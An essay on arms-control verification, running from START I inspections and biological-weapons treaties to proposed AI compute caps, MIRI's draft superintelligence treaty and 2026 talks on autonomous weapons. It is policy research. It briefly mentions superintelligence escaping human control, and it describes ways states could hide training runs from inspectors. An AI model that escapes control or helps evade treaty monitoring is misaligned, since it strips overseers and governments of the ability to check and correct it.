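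The START I treaty of July 1991 limited each country to 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The two governments gave each other lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with technical details, locations and site diagrams. They updated the lists every six months and reported changes in between. Inspectors only had to check whether a site matched its entry, which was a much smaller task than searching a country. A missile found in an unlisted location would be evidence of cheating, even if nobody knew how many others existed.

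The treaty assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. To check that number, inspectors could choose a missile at a base, and the host would cover its warheads and then open the nose. The inspectors could count the shapes under the covers but not see the warheads' design. Each country could make ten such visits a year. If a country had secretly added warheads to one missile in ten, ten random checks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the altered missiles.

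Other rules limited what inspectors could see during their search. They could enter only buildings, rooms and containers large enough to hold the item they were looking for. They brought agreed equipment, and the host took any photographs they wanted. For mobile missiles, one country could ask the other to open the roofs of its shelters so that satellites could count the launchers without inspectors visiting the base.

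Each side had to give up some secrets. A missile on a test flight radios back measurements of its performance, and both sides promised, with narrow exceptions, to leave these signals unencrypted and hand over recordings of them. The data helped the other side calculate how much the missile could lift and how many warheads it released.

START I made each country only partly transparent. Inspectors could not freely choose which military bases to enter, and the treaty did not count warheads in storage. The rules had to work even if every inspector was a spy, because, according to Vaynman, American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence officers and both governments quietly accepted this.

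The treaty is good evidence that careful procedures can ease the trade-off. It is weaker evidence that procedures alone are enough, because Gorbachev was opening up Soviet society at the same time, and the Soviet Union broke up five months after he signed. New START later used simpler versions of the same methods.

Engineers have since worked on instruments for inspecting a warhead itself. An information barrier measures an object but displays only an agreed result, such as whether it matches a declared type. A zero-knowledge proof would show that two objects are the same without revealing anything else about them. But with either method, the inspected country has to be sure that the device records nothing else, and the device's owner may have to reveal how it works to prove this.

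### Domestic politics, superiority and enforcement

Some scholars think domestic politics prevented more agreements than the fear of spying did. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks objected because they feared the other side would cheat. They argue that governments could have satisfied the hawks with stricter monitoring, but that it would have exposed too many secrets.

The paper's own evidence suggests that politics mattered more than this. The appendix quotes the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who wrote that opposition to inspections was mainly an effort "to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Soviet commanders were protecting their reputations as well as their country. After Gorbachev overruled them, inspections seemed less dangerous partly because different people were judging the danger. According to the appendix, the United States also sometimes proposed inspections it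 would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse, and more monitoring cannot satisfy officials who demand it in order to prevent an agreement.

A government may also refuse limits because it hopes to win the arms race. Coe and Vaynman argue that even this government should prefer a deal that gives it what it would have won by racing, without the expense. But they assume that both sides expect the same result. In the example above, an arms race would leave A with 12 and B with 6. If A expects 13.5 and B expects 7.5, they want 21 between them from a prize worth 20, and no division will satisfy both. Nixon and Kissinger were similarly optimistic about multiple warheads in 1972. Inspections cannot settle such a disagreement, because it is about who will build better weapons in the future.

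The model is least convincing about what happens after someone detects cheating. In the model, the evidence is public, A never sees a violation where none exists, and A responds immediately. Coe and Vaynman argue that a slow response is no reason to refuse a deal, because A would have been just as slow without one. This argument fails if the agreement itself slows A's response by encouraging A to cut its forces or explain away bad news.

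If A acts on only half of the violations it detects in the model, an inspectorate that catches 50% of B's attempts deters no better than one that catches 25% would if A acted on every detection. That is below the 27.5% detection rate that the deal needed.

For years, the worst Saddam could expect for delaying inspectors in Iraq while his men cleared a site was continued sanctions and very limited military strikes, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2010). It adds that Russia and France had assured him they would block any American proposal for UN military action. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* credits the inspectors with removing most of Iraq's prohibited capabilities despite its obstruction. Even when a government detects a violation, it may stay silent because presenting the evidence would reveal how its spies obtained it.

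In 1946, Bernard Baruch wanted to deny the great powers a veto over punishment for violations. The 2015 agreement with Iran included a milder version of his idea, under which a single party could restore UN sanctions and no permanent member of the Security Council could stop it. The United States left the agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. In June 2025, American aircraft bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and that August, Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring sanctions.

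## Whether limits on AI development could be checked

Inspectors in Iran could count centrifuges and weigh uranium. A finished AI model is harder to inspect because it is a computer file that its owner can copy quickly and store almost anywhere. Most proposals for limiting advanced AI would therefore cap the amount of computing a developer may use to train a model, and inspectors would count chips and check what the chips were doing.

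### Why some dual-use technologies are harder to limit

Nearly all weapons technology is dual-use to some degree, but governments have managed to limit only some of it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe attribute the difference to two features of a technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Wider use worsens the trade-off between transparency and security, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

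Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies by these features and compared the results with the history of negotiations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements came most easily. | Warships and aircraft. States agreed on limits but avoided or restricted inspections. |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Plants that make nuclear fuel. States accepted intrusive inspections. | Drones, cyber weapons and spacecraft since 1970. Almost every attempt failed. |

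They call the combination of similar appearance and many uses a "dead zone", and their main example is anti-satellite weapons. In the 1960s American analysts could tell Soviet scientific satellites from possible weapons, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspectors to enforce its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both armies and businesses had come to rely on satellites. When the superpowers discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban could reveal too many secrets.

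The pattern fits Vaynman and Volpe's theory, but they assigned the categories themselves, and only two technologies had the most favourable combination. Verification may also have been partly an excuse, since the United States was developing its own anti-satellite missile in 1984.

A technology can also become easier to verify. The 1964 American proposal to freeze missiles required inspections partly because Soviet spacecraft and military missiles used the same boosters and similar pads. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had grown much larger, so American analysts could tell the two programmes apart from a distance.

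### Where AI fits

By these criteria, AI in general belongs in the dead zone. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker, and its owner can change its task with new instructions. Companies, hospitals and armed forces use AI for so many purposes that inspectors would have to see inside much of the economy to check all of it.

Training the most advanced models is a narrower activity. It takes thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) counts fewer than 20 plants in the world that make the leading chips. Uranium enrichment is similar in that civilian and military programmes use the same equipment, but only in a small number of places. If a cap applied to every large training run, inspectors would also not have to judge whether a model was for civilian or military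 use.

The comparison with uranium is open to dispute because inspecting an AI data centre could expose more secrets than inspecting a nuclear fuel plant. Vaynman and Volpe think governments accepted nuclear inspections partly because a fuel plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. A large AI data centre may serve both thousands of businesses and an intelligence agency. Scher and Thiergart expect that in some scenarios the code and models inside would be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the locations of its nuclear weapons. Like spacecraft, AI training could also become too hard to check without exposing other secrets if developers learn to spread it across many small sites.

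### What inspectors could measure

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that operators are using known data centres as declared, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating a few short segments of it in a data centre that both sides trusted. The operator would supply the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during training. If the results matched, the declared run was probably genuine. Inspectors could then subtract the confirmed work from the total that the chips could have performed, and see whether enough remained for a banned run. Scher and Thiergart point out that this calculation is difficult because chips often repeat work to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ arithmetic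 operations might use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and a cheat could hide other work in the difference.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could expose a violation that the others missed:

1. Security features inside the chips keep a record of what the chips do.
2. Taps on the connections between chips intercept their data, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors measure power use and other physical signs, which show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
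4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward employees who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview employees.
6. Intelligence agencies use spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations.

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need little new technology, but the chip features, taps and sensors are much less ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around this hardware until researchers solve several problems, such as how to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design and contains no back door.

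Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and introduce particular methods.

| Method | What it could show | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Where the declared chips are | Under 1 year |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Whether those chips are still there | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Construction of large data centres, chip plants and power supplies | Under 1 year |
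| Slow connections between groups of chips | That the groups are not sharing a large training run | Under 1 year |
| Comparison of power use and data traffic with approved work | Whether chips have changed tasks | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Whether anyone has moved them | 2 to 4 years |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the operator's records are true | 1 to 5 years |
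| Secure processors attached to AI chips | What the chips are doing, without revealing the code | 2 to 5 years |

These estimates date from November 2024 and assume that governments act as urgently as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Several methods still needed basic research, and the estimated years start only when that research is funded.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is among the most promising ways to enforce limits on AI development without new chips. Thousands of chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a much smaller group can answer users' questions and send out only text. Inspectors could let a group of 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. They could check the cables with visits and cameras, and would not need to see the code.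 The restriction would make it hard to run models that produce images or video, and it would fail if developers found ways to train over slow connections.

Power readings are easier to fake. An operator might disguise training as ordinary use by running it 20% less efficiently, which a government could afford. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly while they record the power use of an approved task, so that they can later recognise power use that doesn't match.

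Inspectors could avoid much of this technical work if operators let them read all the code, but few governments would agree to that. A proposed alternative is a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a sealed box, monitor the chip's work and report only whether that work was permitted. If anyone opened the box, the chip would destroy itself. The processor would raise the same problem of trust as the instruments for inspecting warheads.

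Finding undeclared chips is a separate problem. Satellites can photograph a large data centre but are unlikely to show whether it runs AI. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. That would work better for new chips than for the millions already sold, which nobody has tracked centrally.

A secret project would also need people, any of whom might report it. If each of 200 participants had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87%. But a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely, which might make that chance far lower.

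### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Four members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a complete treaty based on these methods, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think it would probably escape human control. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and press other countries to join.

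The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored data centre.

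Suppose an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A group of chips at the 16-chip limit would then need about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. But 100 such groups in different places could reach 10²⁴ in about 18 days if their owner could link them without losing efficiency. Progress in distributed training would therefore weaken the limit even if every group stayed within it.

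Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI, deprive people of useful technology and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They believe its methods would be enough if governments adopted them today, but say governments lack the political will. They also estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years.

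Their case for accepting these losses depends on how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who thinks the risk is small could agree with everything they write about verification and still reject the treaty.

### How better algorithms and more chips weaken a cap

A cap on computing does not stop progress, because developers also improve their algorithms and data. Suppose these improvements halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After five years, a training run of about 3 × 10²² operations would produce a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁴ at the start. Sixteen unmonitored H100 chips could finish that run in about eight weeks.

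Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would also prohibit research that makes AI more capable or undermines verification. That ban would be much harder to check than the cap, since researchers can develop an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. The draft relies largely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect forbidden research.

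A growing supply of chips creates another problem, even if algorithms don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it that both agree to stop improving their AI but keep adding chips, with each country's compute doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumes its research, the additional chips help it reach the leader's frozen level sooner. It would need 12 months if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumed a year later, and 5.7 months if it resumed after two years.

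The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. In Gan's example each country receives 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time. Monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month and costs each country 27*m*. If the follower needs *w* months to catch up, its chance of escaping discovery is e^(−*mw*). A cheat who escapes gets 3.2 and one who is caught gets 1, so keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

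2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*), or *mw* ≥ 0.383.

Both countries pay for monitoring whether or not one of them cheats, so its cost does not affect this comparison. However, neither country will sign the agreement unless 2.5 − 27*m* is at least 1, the payoff from racing. The monitoring rate *m* can therefore be no higher than 0.0556. Together, the two conditions require *w* to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

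| Months since the pause began | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, when monitoring costs more than either country gains by not racing. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. Time also runs out sooner when the rivals are more evenly matched. From the start, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

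Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the 19-month figure should not be used to set the terms of a treaty. The example is also optimistic about monitoring. Inspectors would catch only 32% of attempts in time, which makes cheating unattractive on average but would do little to reassure a government that expected to be dominated by a rival that cheated successfully. The example also counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that inspectors might learn.

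However, the result depends on both countries continuing to add chips. An agreement that also froze the chip supply would stop the catch-up time from shrinking in this way, so chip factories may be as important to monitor as data centres.

### How an agreement might end

Governments may hesitate to accept a cap if they cannot see how it would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined major arms control and environmental treaties and found that none contained conditions for deciding that it had achieved its purpose and could lapse. The treaties mainly provided ways for a dissatisfied member to leave.

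Conditions for lifting a cap on AI development are hard to write because the ones that best measure safety are the hardest to verify. A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but the dangers may remain when it arrives, and companies could spend the last months preparing to train enormous models. Governments might instead wait for a period without serious AI accidents. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause one, and a good record with small models would be weak evidence that large ones are safe. A council of experts could judge whether safety research had advanced far enough, though governments would disagree about which dangers mattered most.

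Finke recommends imposing the cap now and deciding later how it could be raised. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap gradually. The conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. The proposal follows the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what limits they would need.

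A country could also leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest-built leading AI data centre so far took about four months. This would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete.

The five-year term is much longer than the 19 months in Gan's example. It would be realistic only if monitoring became much cheaper, the supply of chips stopped growing or governments valued restraint more highly than Gan assumed. Finke expects members to comply mainly to protect their reputations, because the proposal does not assume that they could shut down one another's data centres. Concern for reputation is a weak deterrent to a government that believes cheating would give it a permanent advantage.

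### The objection that AI is too general to count

Some sceptics of arms control argue that AI is a general capability and not a kind of weapon, so governments cannot count and cap it as they did battleships or missiles. History offers some support. Vaynman and Volpe left technologies such as electricity and microprocessors out of their study because these are not weapons in themselves, and they note that no international agreement has limited any of them. But they add that governments had little to gain from such limits, which may not be true of advanced AI.

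Supporters of verification reply that inspectors could count compute even if they have no way to measure intelligence. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and large data centres need a lot of electricity. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies already depends on measuring how much computing power a customer can use.

This answers the claim that there is nothing to count, but a government also has to choose the right thing to count. The Washington treaty set precise limits on battleships, and navies built large cruisers instead. AI developers under a training cap could similarly put more effort into improving models after their main training, or give them more computing time to work on each problem. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule makes anyone safer.

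Governments could limit what models can do, for example by requiring developers to test whether each one could help with biological weapons before releasing it. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could confirm this in principle, although existing chips may not withstand an attack by a powerful state. They are less confident about the tests, because evaluators do not yet know how to uncover everything a model can do.

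### Limits that nobody can yet verify

Inspectors could check a cap on large training runs better than any other limit, but even that would require access that no major power has offered. The methods of Baker and colleagues cover work that uses thousands of chips for months, so they would not detect small models or most research on algorithms. They also could not recall a model once people had copied it, and many developers publish their models for anyone to download. Scher and Thiergart warn that very capable AI could help a government defeat the inspectors.

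Limits on deployed military software would be even harder to check. A targeting program may run on a few chips inside a drone or a command post, far too few for a compute limit to cover. Its owner can replace it overnight, so an inspector who approved one version could not know whether the unit was still using it. Inspecting the code closely might also show an enemy how the weapon recognises its targets, and therefore how to deceive it.

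A rule requiring human control, which diplomats have discussed for years in talks on autonomous weapons, would also be hard to verify. Someone who watches a drone destroy a vehicle cannot tell whether a person chose the target, and only the side that fired has the records that could show this.

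## Bans on kinds of weapon: biological weapons and autonomous weapons

States have sometimes given up a whole kind of weapon without a reliable way to check one another. Neither the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention nor the 1995 ban on blinding lasers has inspectors. The laser ban has held so far, but the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on an enormous scale.

### Why some bans hold

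Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a ban has to be both desirable and feasible. States are more likely to want a ban when the weapon has little military value and seems unusually cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising. A ban is easier to keep when it draws a clear line, armies can obey it in practice, each side can tell whether the other is obeying, and few states have to agree.

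Military value matters most in their account. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical ones, but their owners keep them because nothing else has the same effect. Most states have given up chemical weapons, although these have some military value. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), an earlier version of the argument published by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that even the threat of gas slows an army by making soldiers fight in masks.

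In 1899 European powers agreed not to use projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters instead, which the wording allowed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then banned any use of gas in war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would stop binding them if another country broke it, so they had promised only not to use gas first. During the Second World War the main armies in Europe kept large stocks of gas but did not use them against each other in battle. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against armies that could not retaliate with gas.

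This restraint did not depend on inspectors. Soldiers notice a gas attack at once, so the delay before discovery (*n* in the repeated game described earlier) is very short, and their own side can soon retaliate. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

Limits on submarines and bombers failed even though violations were easy to see. Maritime law required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried to comply early in the First World War, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. Governments repeated much the same rule in 1930 and 1936, but the United States abandoned it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

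Air attack was also hard to limit, because a mistake could end restraint. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany avoided bombing populated areas of each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler began the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that complete bans have generally lasted better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

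The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. It forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power, so technical progress has not made it obsolete. Armies gave up little, because they are still allowed to dazzle an enemy temporarily. CNAS admits it is not obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed.

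People tend to judge a weapon's military value in hindsight, which weakens this account. If armies gave up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that it must have been nearly useless. Biological weapons are a better test because American officials argued about their military value before the president decided to give them up.

### Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would never use them, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

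Public anger made chemical and biological weapons hard for the government to ignore. The army was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near a site in Utah where it was testing nerve gas. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons. Officials found that germs were awkward weapons because they take days to make people ill and their spread depends on the weather. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with biological weapons.

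Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, however, had suggested that aircraft could use biological weapons to infect people across a very large area. The better argument for giving them up was that the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Henry Kissinger, added that germs might give poorer countries a cheap way to kill on a similar scale, and that American research would show them how. The United States therefore had more to lose than to gain from developing biological weapons further.

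In the payoff table used earlier, refraining alone was worth 0 and an arms race was worth 1. Suppose instead that refraining alone is worth 1.5, because nuclear weapons deter a biological attack and the state saves the cost of a programme. Let mutual restraint be worth 3 and arming alone 2, and let *p* be the probability that the rival complies. The expected value of refraining is then 1.5 + 1.5*p*, and that of arming is 1 + *p*. Refraining is better even if the rival is certain to cheat (*p* = 0), so the state can sign a ban without inspections.

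This reasoning depends on the victim of an attack knowing whom to punish. A government that secretly spread a disease might escape retaliation, because its victims could mistake the outbreak for a natural one.

### A convention without inspectors

Britain proposed in 1968 to deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and its draft treaty included a procedure for investigating complaints. The Soviet Union resisted the separation until March 1971, when it offered a draft with weaker provisions. The United States, which had already given up biological weapons on its own, accepted a treaty without inspections.

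The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Members can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself.

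Soviet leaders approved a much larger biological weapons programme within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention. They hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to make germs that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, one of its senior managers, moved to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Sakharov had expected Soviet leaders to be similarly distrustful of American restraint on the hydrogen bomb.

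In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious but could not prove their case, because satellite photographs could not show what was growing inside the laboratory. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. Russia agreed that year to let Britain and the United States visit its laboratories, but the visits soon stopped and never covered the main military sites. The US State Department still believes that Russia has an offensive programme.

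The Biological Weapons Convention did not stop secret weapons programmes in the Soviet Union, its most important test, or in South Africa, a member that ran one in the 1980s. It may even have encouraged some Soviet officials by giving their country the chance to be the only great power with such weapons. But nearly 190 states have joined, none openly claims a right to have biological weapons, and there has been no confirmed biological attack by one state on another since 1945. Doubts about the weapons' usefulness may explain much of that record. The ban's effect is clearer in 1992, when it gave Britain and the United States grounds to demand that Russia close a programme it would otherwise have been free to continue.

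### The inspection plan that failed in 2001

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add checks on compliance. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and inspectors would have visited some of them and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials said the visits would endanger biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information without catching cheats. That December, they proposed ending the negotiations.

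The objection about cheating was reasonable, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would at least make a programme as large as the Soviet one harder to hide. Keeping inspectors out for the sake of secrecy also shielded work whose defensive purpose they might have disputed. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American researchers had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called this work defensive.

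Vaynman and Volpe found that most failed negotiations involved technology whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart and whose civilian uses were widespread. Biology has both features. Governments are still considering stronger checks. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly agreed without a vote in December 2024 to ask members for their views on an international agency for biological safety and security.

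### The proposed rules for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Some are decades old, such as warship guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor would react too slowly, and the Israeli Harpy drone, which circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it. Newer systems use AI to recognise vehicles or people in camera images.

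Most proposals on autonomous weapons combine bans with regulations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people directly. It would restrict the rest, for example, by allowing armies to use them only against certain military targets, for a limited time and in a limited area, while someone supervises and can switch them off.

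By Lamberth and Scharre's criteria, the prohibitions should last longer than the restrictions. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people resembles the ban on blinding lasers because it depends on what the weapon is meant to do. Limits on area and duration are more like the old rules for submarines and bombers. An army under pressure could easily break them by accident or argue that it had not broken them.

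The restrictions still have a purpose, because a complete ban would cover ships' missile defences, which navies will not give up and which cause little concern when no civilians are nearby.

| | Blinding lasers | Biological weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military value** | Low, because armies may still dazzle | Low for states with nuclear weapons | High for armies now at war |
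| **What separates legal from illegal** | The purpose of the design | The purpose of the work | How much a person decides |
| **How others might discover a violation** | From soldiers' injuries | Usually from an accident or a defector | From captured software or a defector |
| **Who could build the weapon** | Advanced arms industries | Any state with modern laboratories | Any state that can program drones |

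### Why armies at war want autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam. If the drone can recognise its target and steer itself for the last part of the flight, it can still hit the target after losing the signal. Autonomy also reduces the number of operators needed. Operators in Ukraine increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one, according to RBC-Ukraine, although manufacturers expect a person to keep deciding whether to strike.

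*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Most drones still have human pilots, so their success does not prove that autonomous ones would do as well. But an army that depends on drones and keeps losing them to jamming has an obvious reason to try autonomous ones.

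Observers disagree about whether anyone has used a fully autonomous weapon. Semafor's *UN Secretary-General seeks ban on AI weapons* cites reports that Ukraine killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'*, an Agence France-Presse story, says that Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine. Experts cited in International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* say there is no evidence that such weapons are in use. Extensive film of the war in Ukraine has not settled the question because it does not show whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

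Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating features that outsiders can observe, such as a drone's size, weight and payload. Such limits would be easier to check than limits on software, but they would also restrict drones with human pilots, and no army in Ukraine would accept that. They also note that states may find it easier to ban a weapon before their armed forces depend on it. Armies at war are adopting autonomy step by step, so there may be no clear event, like a first test flight, to show governments that this opportunity is ending.

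### What the objecting states say

In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained. In 2023 the committee had passed a resolution by 164 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, but that resolution mainly requested a report. About as many states therefore supported the more demanding text in 2026. The United States did not vote against the 2023 resolution.

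Assembly resolutions like these are not binding. The formal talks take place under the CCW, where any of the 128 parties can block a decision.

In a paper for the CCW's November conference, described by the Bulgarian news site Actualno, the United States argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons and that nobody has shown these weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively harmful. It said that autonomy, used well, could help armies obey those laws and put civilians at less risk. It also said that governments could agree on non-binding rules faster than on a treaty and update them as technology changed, without creating separate legal regimes for countries that ratified a treaty and those that did not. It proposed spending five years on such rules.

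The point about updating has some merit, since members of the Biological Weapons Convention have spent decades failing to strengthen it. But the laser ban has not needed updating, because it defines the banned weapons by their purpose. The claim about civilians depends on how well particular autonomous weapons work. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, says such systems have trouble understanding context and are very likely to misidentify targets. Governments would need evidence about reliability to settle this, but they have dropped the subject from the main negotiating text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how Russia, the United States and others weakened a CCW expert report in September. The final version still said that the law requires human control and judgement, but no longer mentioned predictability,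 reliability or ethics.

Russia also says that existing law is enough. In 2023 it objected that the General Assembly resolution would undermine the CCW's expert group. That is a reasonable argument for negotiating in one place, but Russia has since obstructed the group's talks too.

China's position is less clear. It has supported a ban on using autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and in 2022 it proposed banning only weapons that met several criteria, one of which was that nobody could switch them off. Few armies would want such a weapon. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's approach "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

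### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the one in December 2021 ended with a mandate to "elaborate" possible measures, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026, 76 states were ready to start negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

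The next conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over when observers could speak, so delegates met informally all week and never reviewed how members were carrying out the convention. About 100 countries supported regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Reports differ on France and Germany: International Business Times UK lists both among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

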